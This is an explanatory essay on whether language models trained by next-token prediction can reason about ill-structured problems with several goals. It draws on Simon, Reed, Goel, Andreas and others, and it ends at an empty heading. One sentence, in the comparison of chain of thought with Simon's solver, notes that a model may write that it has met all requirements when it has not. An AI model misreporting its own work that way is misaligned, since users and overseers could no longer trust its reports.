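# Whether next-token prediction can produce reasoning with several goals on ill-structured problems

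## How language models are trained and why their reasoning is doubted

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and returns more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers begin training each one with next-token prediction, in which the network receives the start of a passage and has to assign a high probability to the piece of text that comes next. Researchers disagree about whether a system that began as a text predictor can reason about problems such as where an ageing parent should live. Someone making that decision has to consider safety, cost, the parent's independence and the strain on the rest of the family, with no formula for trading these off and no test that can show the decision was correct.

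Prominent people disagree on this question, and *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, quotes some of them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text accurately also learns about the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. As of 2026, though, training on language in their sense is only part of how developers make a model.

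### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before training, developers fix a vocabulary of tokens, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which builds longer pieces by merging characters that often occur together. The pieces need not make linguistic sense. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) connects this with the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". Vocabulary size varies among the six models whose training history the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Five use 250,624 tokens, and the smallest uses 64,256.

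Given any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In The Yale Review's example, "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and "grapes" should get a very low one.

The training program measures error with the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. For a text of T tokens and a model with weights θ,

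$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text runs "After dinner she paid the bill twice", and take just the last three tokens.

| True token | Probability from the model | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| bill | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| twice | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average is 2.23, and "twice" accounts for more than two thirds of the total. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the true tokens a little more probable. If "twice" goes from 0.01 to 0.02, the average falls to 2.00. If "the" goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the average barely moves. So better predictions of hard-to-guess tokens can lower the loss considerably. "Twice" is unlikely after "paid the bill" alone, but more likely if the story has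 already established that the woman is forgetful, and a model that learns this has a lower loss.

The three probabilities multiply to 0.00125, the probability the model gave to the whole continuation, so the right-hand column sums to minus the logarithm of 0.00125, apart from rounding. By the chain rule of probability, the same holds for a text of any length. Sceptics stress that the loss scores one token at a time, while their opponents stress that the sum of these scores determines the probability of the entire text.

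### True text in training, the model's own text in use

People use "next-token prediction" for two procedures, one that trains a model and one that generates text with it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the debate often conflates the two.

In training, the model always predicts from the true earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. When the program scores "twice" in the example, it supplies "the bill" as input, whatever the model would have written there. If the model's most likely continuation after "paid" was "for the wine", that worsens its score only at that position, because the next prediction starts from the true text again.

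To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input, feeds the result back in, and repeats. The program has no true text with which to correct an error, so the error stays in the input for every later token. Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate this familiar worry with an error rate of 0.01 per token, which makes the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens about 0.86.

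They regard this as the less fundamental of two problems. The calculation assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes mistakes only when generating text, in which case a separate program could check the output and backtrack. But teacher forcing might also fail to produce an accurate predictor, since the true earlier tokens can reveal so much of the answer that the model doesn't have to learn how to find it. Checking the output could not then recover a plan that the model had never learned.

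### From base model to reasoning model

Pre-training is the first stage and takes most of the computing power. For its largest model, with about 375 billion weights, the K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. Training by prediction alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages contain plenty of both. The training text is no longer all written by people. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pre-training data, some of them made to exhibit reasoning and planning.

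Mid-training uses the same loss as pre-training but different text. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and the later, narrower stages, typically with more specialised data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose 100 billion tokens of mid-training deliberately include instructions and "thinking traces", or reasoning written out step by step. The K2 Team uses about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage and adds records of models carrying out tasks with tools. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now generally have a mid-training stage, though developers have published little about how they build it. A 2026 base model may therefore have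 been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning before any reinforcement learning begins.

Instruction tuning teaches a model that continues text to respond to requests. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. This supervised fine-tuning differs from pretraining only in the choice of text. It uses the same token-level cross-entropy loss, as the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains. The amount of text is no longer small, and the K2 Team's largest model was trained on 330 billion tokens of it.

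Learning from human preferences relies on judgements of complete responses, whereas the cross-entropy loss compares single tokens with a given text. A worker sees several responses to one prompt and picks the best. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives crowd workers. The Olmo team skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

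Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and the update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.25. In a common version of the method, the update raises the probability of each correct answer with a weight proportional to 0.75, its reward minus the average, and lowers the probability of each wrong answer with a weight proportional to 0.25. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developers supply only the test, not an answer for the model to copy. The test may compare the model's answer with a known result or score the outcome of a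 longer task. For example, the K2 Team lets its models act in a software sandbox, use a search engine or converse with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each generated token is fed back in as input, so later steps can use earlier partial results. Models can learn to do this from worked examples, and reinforcement learning then shapes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering, and in the process to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Ettinger and colleagues built two kinds of model from the same base: Olmo 3 Think, which writes a chain of thought first, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

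Developers run these stages in different orders, and some repeat them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this later training, summarises the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model: a little fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the model so far, then reinforcement learning again. The K2 Team trains five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merges their weights into one model, and then fine-tunes that model.

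The models people use in 2026 have passed through all these stages, with minor exceptions (the K2 Team's overview of its largest model mentions no round of training on human preferences), so their successes do not by themselves show what prediction training achieves. Olmo 3.1 Think, at 32 billion weights, scores 78.1 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same institute's previous instruction-tuned model of that size scores 0.9 per cent. But the two models differ in pre-training data, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Separating the contributions requires comparing checkpoints from different stages of a single model, or leaving stages out. Ettinger and colleagues left stages out for Olmo 3 RL-Zero, applying RLVR directly to the base model on problems they had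 screened for overlap with the earlier training text.

### The sceptical argument

The case against language models draws on several authors, who do not all assert every part of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Next-token training rewards one local thing, a high probability for the token that comes next.
2. The trained system inherits that limit. It continues text plausibly and has no aims of its own to pursue or to weigh against each other.
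3. Ill-structured problems, which come without a settled goal, list of options or test of success, need a solver that sets and weighs goals itself.
4. Where models seem to solve such problems, people have supplied the structure.
5. Later reinforcement learning only selects among things that the predictor could already do.
6. Therefore language models cannot, on their own, reason with several goals on ill-structured problems.

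Wyatt and colleagues state the claim about local reward in technical terms. They argue that next-token prediction encourages a model to favour tokens that are likely in the short term over long-run coherence, and that the model generates text without committing to an overall plan. They attribute weak long-range planning and accumulating errors to the objective itself. Someone who disagrees will reply that, by the chain rule, a model cannot give a whole text its correct probability unless it gets the long-range dependencies right.

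A separate, more philosophical question is whether the training objective limits what the finished system can do or is only where its development started. The Yale Review's essay takes the sceptical side, arguing that people seek out information, intervene in the world and care what happens as a result, while a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls it an engineering fact that language models predict the next token, but holds that this suffices for solving reasoning problems they have not seen before. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started selling and refining it as one. On this view, developers who optimise a text predictor for answering questions have made a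 question-answerer.

The remaining claims about problems and people come mainly from Herbert Roitblat, who has long criticised the idea that current methods lead to general intelligence. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that every past success of AI was on a well-structured problem, such as chess, and that a general intelligence would have to create the possible moves itself when nobody has specified them. For the ageing parent, that means noticing that relocating to another town would separate her from her friends, even if nobody had listed them as something to consider.

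Roitblat calls what people contribute "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen human contributions to the problem-solving of generative AI, including the training data, the network's design, the choice of problems, the feedback and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting parameters by gradient descent to reduce the loss step by step. He compares the credit that models receive to that of a runner who drives to within a few feet of the finishing line and walks across. He thinks language models look general because people have found ways to turn many different problems into one, the paraphrasing of text patterns. He adds that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it, so a high test score does not prove general reasoning. An opponent can accept this and still ask for experiments that distinguish between the methods.

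Without the claim about reinforcement learning, the argument would apply only to base models. The claim is plausible because RLVR strengthens answers that the model has itself produced and has nothing to strengthen when every attempt fails, which suggests that the ability was present from the start. But a model's attempts change during training, so many small selections might add up to a procedure that the base model would practically never have produced. Which of these happens is an empirical question, separate from Roitblat's complaint that people provide the feedback and decide how the model should change in response.

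### Three readings of the question

"Can next-token prediction produce this kind of reasoning?" has three readings, and a person can consistently say yes to one and no to another.

The question may be about prediction alone, in which case the relevant evidence comes from base models and from small networks that researchers train from scratch on a single task. Mid-training complicates this reading. If the mid-training text includes reasoning traces from a model that has been through reinforcement learning, the base model learns by pure prediction to imitate what the other model learned through reinforcement.

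The question may be about prediction combined with reinforcement learning, which is how current reasoning models are trained. Comparing such a model with its own base model is more informative here than scoring the trained model alone.

Or it may be about either kind of model with human framing, where people state the aims, narrow the options or decide what counts as success. For example, a long prompt about the ageing parent might name four aims, rank them, describe three homes and ask for a recommendation. A short one might be just "Mum fell again last week. What should we do?" A good reply to the long prompt shows that a model can weigh aims it is given. The short prompt also tests whether it can work out what the aims are.

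## What makes a problem ill-structured

Whether language models can solve ill-structured problems depends partly on what makes a problem ill-structured. The usual starting point is *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and of research on human problem-solving. Simon noted that people define such problems only by what they lack, and he wanted to describe what they are. He also concluded that they were not beyond the AI methods of his day. If he was right, sceptics can still argue that ill-structured problems need a solver that sets its own goals, but it is no longer obvious that a machine cannot do this.

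### Six conditions, applied to a house

Simon thought a well-structured problem couldn't be formally defined, so he listed six conditions and considered a problem well structured to the extent that it meets them. His main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house, provided that the architect is trying to create a new design rather than using a standard plan.

1. *There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.* A sudoku has such a test. A house has none at the start, because a family size and a budget leave most of what would make the house a good one unsaid.
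2. *The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between in a problem space*, meaning the set of situations that could come up on the way to a solution. For a house this would have to include domes, A-frames and cantilevers, in every material from field stone to camel hide. Simon includes ice, and reminds the reader that someone has done it.
3. *The solver can represent the possible moves, including illegal ones that it might still consider.* An architect can begin with the floor plan, the façade or a list of needs, and nobody could write down in advance every change that might then occur to them.
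4. *Any knowledge the solver can gain about the problem fits into its problem spaces.* Halfway through, an architect may remember a building from a holiday and see an option that was not on the table before.
5. *If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.* Architects make models because plans alone don't show how the parts will look together, and the models fall short too. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though he presumably didn't design them to.
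6. *All of this holds in practice, with a feasible amount of computation and search.* Someone might object that whatever the architect will think of is already in their memory or reference library, so the problem space exists after all. Simon replies that some of it turns up only late, after a long search or almost by accident.

Under the sixth condition, whether a problem is well structured depends partly on the solver, because what is feasible depends on the solver's computing power and, Simon adds, patience. Structure is also a matter of degree, because a problem can meet only some of the conditions, or nearly meet them. The family deciding where an ageing parent should live has a problem near the ill-structured end. It fails the first condition. It also fails the fifth, because they can't predict how she would take to a care home.

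### Why proofs and chess fail too

Even finding a proof in formal logic can be an ill-structured problem. A mechanical checker can test any proposed proof, and there is no outside world to predict, but the problem may not meet the third and fourth conditions. The rules of inference fix the legal moves, yet someone looking for a proof may want to try other steps, such as working backwards from an unproved statement. They may also bring in knowledge from elsewhere, for example by reasoning about the logic from outside or borrowing the plan of a similar proof. If a well-structured problem requires all such resources to be specified beforehand, theorem-proving is ill structured for anyone who thinks of a new one while working on the proof. People said that the theorem-provers of the time failed on difficult theorems for lack of ingenuity. Simon thought that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally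 involves going outside the original problem space.

Chess also has difficulties with the first and fifth conditions. A best move exists in principle, but programs of Simon's day could not calculate it, so they chose the move that scored highest on an approximate measure and could still lose. The score is a prediction about the real game, and the opponent often does something unexpected. Moves on the real board also cannot be taken back, so each exchange leaves the player with a new problem. Simon therefore describes chess as well structured while the player considers a single move, but ill structured over the whole game. He adds, admitting to a little exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised.

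That remark seems to concede much to those who say that the person who formalises a problem does the real work of solving it, a complaint Roitblat now makes about language models. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had earlier answered that, if this were true, a person given several tasks of the same kind would have a problem only with the first, since the others need no new formulation. Their answer shows that solving a formalised problem takes real work, but not that a machine could do the formalising, and Simon granted that much of the effort goes into giving problems their structure.

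### Simon's design for a solver

Simon explained how people solve a problem like the house by drawing on Walter Reitman's analysis of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. Almost the only constraint given at the start is that the piece must be a fugue, and the composer generates the rest while working. The composer expands "fugue" into exposition, development and conclusion, then "exposition" into thematic material and countermaterial, and so on, much as a sentence divides into subject and predicate.

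Simon's solver has two main parts. One is a problem solver like the General Problem Solver, an early program that he had helped to build. That program compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference between them, and looks up an operation that reduces it. It is serial, so it can handle only a little information at a time. The other part is a recognition system attached to a very large long-term memory. For the house, they would work together roughly like this:

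1. The solver starts with a few goals and constraints, such as the number of rooms and the client's budget (which, Simon remarks, the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2).
2. The words "design a house" evoke from memory some matters to settle early, such as the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame, together with a rough order of work.
3. The solver turns to one component, say the heating. This evokes requirements, such as keeping the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and options, such as different fuels.
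4. The heating now has a test and a list of options, so it has become a well-structured problem, and the solver works on it by ordinary means.
5. Meanwhile the recognition system scans the design so far, including any drawings and models. When it recognises something familiar, it retrieves related information and adds it to the problem space, interrupting the solver if necessary. The solver then continues with a slightly different problem.

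At any moment the solver is working on a well-structured problem, but the problem keeps changing. Simon argues that gathering all the relevant knowledge at the outset would not prevent this. A serial solver would still have to find each item when it needed it, and its shifts of attention would look to an observer like the same series of changes to the problem. A robot's problem changes in a similar way, except that unexpected information comes from its surroundings as well as from its memory.

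On this view, a problem appears ill structured whenever a limited processor has access to a very large store of information that might be relevant. Simon suggests that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in the size of this store, in which case solving them requires no fundamentally new kind of process. In 1973 he had little direct evidence. He admitted that existing programs lacked the very large memory his design relies on, and he left aside most of the question of how a machine would perceive its surroundings or understand instructions. He could, however, point to a program, built with John Hayes, that translated simple written puzzles into a form that something like the General Problem Solver could use.

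Simon acknowledges that the design also has a weakness. An architect working on one component can undo the solution to another after forgetting the reasons for it. The finished house may then meet every requirement the architect thinks of at the end but violate some that it met earlier, perhaps without the architect noticing. Other requirements may never come to mind. Professional training reduces the danger by teaching architects to divide the work into parts that affect each other as little as possible and to settle some general matters first. Even so, an architect who begins with the façade will produce a different house from one who begins with the floor plan.

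Organisations take more care over conflicting requirements. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 description of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords stated in general terms the speed, range, armour and offensive power they wanted, and specialists in guns, engines, torpedoes and signalling then joined one after another. Towards the end, the requirements usually turned out to conflict, and the departments, about fourteen in all, worked out compromises at round-table conferences. Deciding how much armour to give up for speed is reasoning with several goals. Simon's diagram of his solver has no separate component for this, so his account explains where goals come from better than how to trade them off.

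### How far a chain of thought resembles this solver

Simon suggested that an architect's whole design process could run on rules of the form "if this has come up, think of that", with each new element prompting the next. A language model's chain of thought can grow in a similar way. If the model writes that a care home is in another town, those words may make a remark about the parent's friends more probable, and that remark can influence every later step. The growing text then serves as the changing problem space, and the model's weights serve as the long-term memory.

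Simon's problem solver is separate from his recognition system, which can interrupt it. A language model uses the same network for both jobs and has no component reserved for checking whether something relevant has come up, so whether it stops to reconsider depends on what it has learned to do. The General Problem Solver also explicitly tests whether it has reached its goal. A chain of thought need not include such a test, and the model may write that it has met all the requirements when it has not.

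The comparison with Simon's serial solver is also loose. A model writes one token at a time, but each prediction can draw on all the text in its input, whereas Simon's solver can take in only a few items at once. A requirement at the start of the input is therefore still available to the model at the end, when an architect might have forgotten it. But the model may still violate the requirement, because available text can fail to affect the output.

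Simon's diagram connects the solver to an external environment that can contradict its expectations. A chain of thought without tools also lacks this connection, and a model gets this kind of correction only if it can run code, search the web or ask someone. Simon also distinguishes temporary changes to a problem's representation from lasting ones, which he calls learning. A model normally makes only temporary changes while writing an answer, because its weights stay fixed.

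None of these differences rules out a predictor that solves ill-structured problems. If Simon is right that supplying goals largely means recognising features and recalling what goes with them, a network trained on a lot of text about houses or elderly parents might well learn to do it. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably it does so.

### Hard, underspecified, wicked and insight problems

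Hard problems are not necessarily ill structured. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2015) gives the example of checkers (draughts). In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program that would never lose. The proof had occupied hundreds of computers for nearly two decades, because the pieces have about 500 billion billion possible arrangements. Reed still counts the game as well structured, since the rules fix the moves and the end. Simon's sixth condition partly supports this view, since it requires each basic step to be feasible but not the whole search. However, his argument about chess suggests that such a game can be ill structured for a human player, who can't search to the end and has to rely on a rough idea of what a good position looks like.

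An underspecified problem lacks information that somebody could supply. "Book a table for Friday" lacks a time and a number of guests, and asking for both makes the problem well structured. But Simon's architect can talk to the client at length and still have very incomplete goals. The message "Mum fell again last week. What should we do?" is both underspecified and ill structured. Questions can establish where she lives and what the family can afford, but nobody has a ready answer about how much independence she should give up to lower her risk of falling.

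Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems in social planning in 1973, the same year as Simon's paper, with examples such as where to build a freeway or how to change a school curriculum. Some of their ten characteristics also apply to design problems, such as having no right or wrong answers, only better and worse ones. But a wicked problem also has no definitive formulation, and one can always regard it as a symptom of another problem. Someone who blames street crime on a lack of opportunity is working on a different problem from someone who blames it on permissiveness. A client and an architect, by contrast, can usually agree that they are trying to produce a house. Rittel and Webber classed chess as "tame" rather than wicked, so their division of problems differs from Simon's.

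An insight problem becomes easy once the solver represents it in a new way. In the mutilated checkerboard problem, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on an eight-by-eight board after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. There are far too many arrangements to try them all. But every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it.

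The rules and the legal moves are clear from the beginning, but the solver lacks a useful way of looking at the board, since the rules for placing dominoes don't involve colour. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) contrasts puzzles like this with "move problems", in which the solver receives a clear representation at the start. The difference matters for machines too. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the checkerboard in 1964 as a test for theorem-proving programs. In his formulation, which doesn't use the colours, a standard method called resolution needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the board's size.

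Some psychologists have argued that insight must be a special process, because theories like Simon's had done little to explain it. *What makes an insight problem?* points out an exception, a 1990 study of the checkerboard problem by Simon and Craig Kaplan. They applied the usual theory of problem-solving as search and argued that solvers use rules of thumb to narrow the search.

Reed says that insight problems can be well or ill structured and illustrates this with matchstick puzzles. In one, the solver has to correct IV = III + III by moving a single match, and VI = III + III is plainly a solution. In another, the solver has to correct III = III + III. The answer is to turn the upright match of the plus sign to make III = III = III, but it is unclear whether that counts as a proper equation. People found this kind much harder until the experimenters supplied the missing structure by telling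 them that two equals signs were allowed. After that, they solved it as easily as the others.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Reed had worked with Simon in the 1970s, and his review examines Simon's claim against the following forty years of research. He compares how people represent puzzles, insight puzzles, classroom exercises and design problems, search for solutions, and use analogies and familiar patterns. He finds these processes in all four kinds of problem and agrees with Simon, but adds that they apply differently as problems become less structured. For example, a solved problem often helps people solve a similar puzzle. But when researchers showed people examples before asking them to invent a toy, the inventions resembled the examples, even when people were told to avoid this. However, "search" and "analogy" are such broad terms that finding them in all four kinds of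 problem is fairly weak evidence that no other processes are needed.

*Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) argues for a more substantive difference, based mainly on constraints. The rules of a puzzle or game define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess. The constraints on a design are mostly social or economic, and people can negotiate them. An architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house, or even to live in a tree in the local park, is still designing. The laws of physics are not negotiable, but they leave most of the design open.

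Goel also compared recordings of people thinking aloud. Three expert designers worked on an automated post office, a machine for it, and a teaching package. Two students solved a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. In the right-hand column, 5 plus 5 makes 10, so T must be 0 and 1 is carried to the next column. Overt deductions made up 41 per cent of the statements in the puzzle recordings and 1.3 per cent in the design recordings. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made 7.4 per cent of the 1,122 possible connections between them. One student worked with six parts, the columns of the sum, and made 20 per cent of the possible connections. Goel explains that a student has to deal with every carried digit, while a designer has some freedom to choose which connections matter. The designers also kept and improved their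 partial solutions, whereas a wrong guess in the puzzle does little to help find the right one.

The comparison rests on only five people, and the designers were professionals while the puzzle-solvers were undergraduates, so some of the contrast may reflect expertise. The puzzle, a sum with letters for digits, is also about as deductive as a puzzle can be. Goel concedes that the two kinds of problem are hard to tell apart by their individual states and operations, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description. Simon's claim was about the basic processes, so he could be right that designing a house and solving a puzzle use the same elementary steps, even if people organise those steps very differently.

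Goel's point about negotiation is harder to fit into Simon's design. Simon's solver adds constraints and may sacrifice some of them, but Goel's designers sometimes tried to change the client's brief to suit a solution they already knew. This can be self-serving, but it can also be what the client needs, as when a daughter asks which care home to choose for her mother and a doctor finds that the mother's new tablets are causing her falls. A test that fixes the question in advance and scores only the choice of home would give no credit for that finding.

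## Whether one training objective allows several goals

Next-token prediction trains a model on a single objective, a low loss. A family deciding where an ageing parent should live has several goals and may add more along the way. Sceptics conclude that a system trained on one objective has no aims of its own to weigh against each other. Whether that follows depends on what "goal" means, since people use the word for at least four things when they discuss language models.

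### Four things called a goal

The goal of training is a low loss, but no program computes the loss when someone later asks the model a question.

A prompt can also state a goal, such as "Find a care home within ten miles for less than £1,200 a week." The user has this goal, and the model's reply may or may not serve it.

The people who wrote the text that a model learns to predict usually had goals of their own. A care home manager writing a brochure wants to fill rooms, and a daughter posting on a carers' forum may want advice, or sympathy, or to warn other families.

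Finally, a model might have a lasting aim, meaning a tendency that persists across conversations and leads the model to bring about some outcome even when nobody mentions that outcome. Sceptics mainly deny that models have aims of this kind.

A single training objective doesn't rule out several goals, though it doesn't guarantee them either. An athlete who trains to raise a decathlon's one final score still has to learn ten events. Similarly, a network lowers its average loss over billions of texts by getting better at predicting texts with very different purposes. In later training, developers can also combine several goals in one reward. The claim that a base model's only goal is to predict the next token is true of the training loss, but it needs separate evidence if it is meant to cover the model's lasting aims or the goals it can reason with.

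"Reasoning with several goals" is ambiguous as well, and may mean any of these abilities:

- *Meeting constraints together.* The home must be within ten miles, under a certain price and on one floor. Any home that passes on all counts will do.
- *Trading goals off.* The safest home allows the least independence, so the family has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.
- *Ranking goals in conflict.* The mother refuses to move and the doctor says she can't live alone. If no compromise is available, one of them has to prevail.
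- *Forming new goals.* Someone adds a consideration that nobody had listed, such as her friends.

Meeting several constraints at once does not require judgement, since a spreadsheet filter can do it. But most published tests measure this ability, because a program can check the results.

### Predicting people who have aims

The best-known argument that prediction leads to goal-directed behaviour is in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which describes a writer as someone with beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. These lead to an intention, such as persuading a reader, which leads to a text. The training data contains only the texts, but because the writers' aims influenced their words, a model that infers the aims from the first half of a text will predict the second half better.

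In mathematical terms, the next-token distribution is a mixture over the goals *g* that the writer might have:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_g p(g \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The next-token prediction is an average of the predictions under each goal, weighted by how probable that goal is given $x_{<t}$.

Suppose three kinds of people post on a carers' forum. Some care only about a parent's safety, some only about the parent's independence, and some weigh both. The numbers below are invented.

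| | Safety | Independence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posters | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of opening with "She has fallen twice since March" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of each kind after that sentence | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Chance of continuing "But she would hate to leave her garden" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of each kind after both sentences | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

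The third row comes from Bayes' rule. Multiplying the first two rows gives 0.12, 0.02 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total, 0.18, gives the new probabilities. The last row repeats the calculation with the second sentence.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the safety-minded posters would go on to recommend a care home, as would 10 per cent of the independence-minded and 30 per cent of those who weigh both. A predictor that ignores the opening would assign this recommendation a probability of 0.34. One that uses the opening would assign 0.48 after the first sentence and 0.29 after the second. If a poster recommends a care home after writing only the first sentence, using that sentence reduces the loss on the prediction from 1.08 to 0.74. Training therefore favours a network that infers writers' goals, even though nobody labels the posts with them.

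The second sentence also makes it more likely that the writer has two aims, so a good predictor should expect what such a person would write next, perhaps a question about live-in carers. This requires that some of the forum's posters weighed both safety and independence. If every poster cared about only one, an ideal predictor would produce posts about safety and posts about independence in the right proportions, but no compromises between them.

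Andreas tested a small version of the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and one third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network by next-token prediction alone on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels showing who wrote them. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed everything. Setting the network's internal state to its average for A articles made it generate A statements 89 per cent of the time. The network had learned to write each article as one type of author would, but its articles contradicted each other, and Andreas says that, taken as a whole, it was "clearly not" an agent with something to communicate.

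He also draws on an experiment with GPT-3, which was then a base model. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the model's answers were truthful. With a prompt attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith, 58 per cent were, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20 per cent. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so prediction training alone had made the model's answers depend on what the supposed writer was trying to do. However, 42 per cent of the answers were wrong even with the Professor Smith prompt.

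*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument from aims to reasoning. A transcript on the internet might record a physics professor's answer to a new question. To predict the answer reliably, a model would have to predict how the professor will understand the question and apply what they know, and that requires reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor. This argument is persuasive for a model that predicts such answers accurately, but training may stop far short of that. A model can also lower its loss without learning any physics, for example by learning that professors often begin with "Well, it depends what you mean by".

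### The argument from levels of optimisation

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who call models "just next-token predictors" confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

Alexander points out that a series of nested processes shaped people too. Evolution selected genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when they are wrong. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Yet someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about having children or which sound the teacher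 will make next. Some people, such as celibate monks, even pursue goals that conflict with reproduction. Similarly, a model shaped by prediction need not work by looking up which words tend to follow others. Alexander cites research on how Claude predicts line breaks as an example of a much stranger method.

If this is right, the sceptic can't infer from a narrow training objective that the trained system is narrow, even for a base model. The argument is weaker evidence that models do have several goals. Predictive coding is a theory, and it may not explain where people's competing goals come from. Evolution also gave people hunger, pain and attachment to their families, which can conflict however well people predict. Base models have no obvious counterpart to these, though developers might supply one by later training a model to be helpful, harmless and brief.

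Grzankowski and colleagues, who compare language models to Play-Doh, also discuss WD-40, a product whose function didn't change. They hold that WD-40 isn't really a lubricant, although many people use it as one, because its maker designed it to displace water and seems not to have reformulated it for lubrication. By that standard, a base model prompted to give advice is still a text predictor, and only further training can make it an adviser. Their argument about function therefore supports multi-goal reasoning only in models that have had such training.

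Their second argument is about explanation. If one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice, both predict tokens, so prediction can't explain why the baseball model can name who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is very bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They argue that the explanation must include what each model has learned about larger patterns in text. They compare this with biology, where some theorists tried to explain evolution entirely in terms of genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, which disrupts the genome they belong to. To understand this, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the gene. The comparison makes a good case for describing language models at more than one level, but a higher-level description, such as "it has learned a lot about baseball", need not include goals.

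### Imitating aims and settling conflicts

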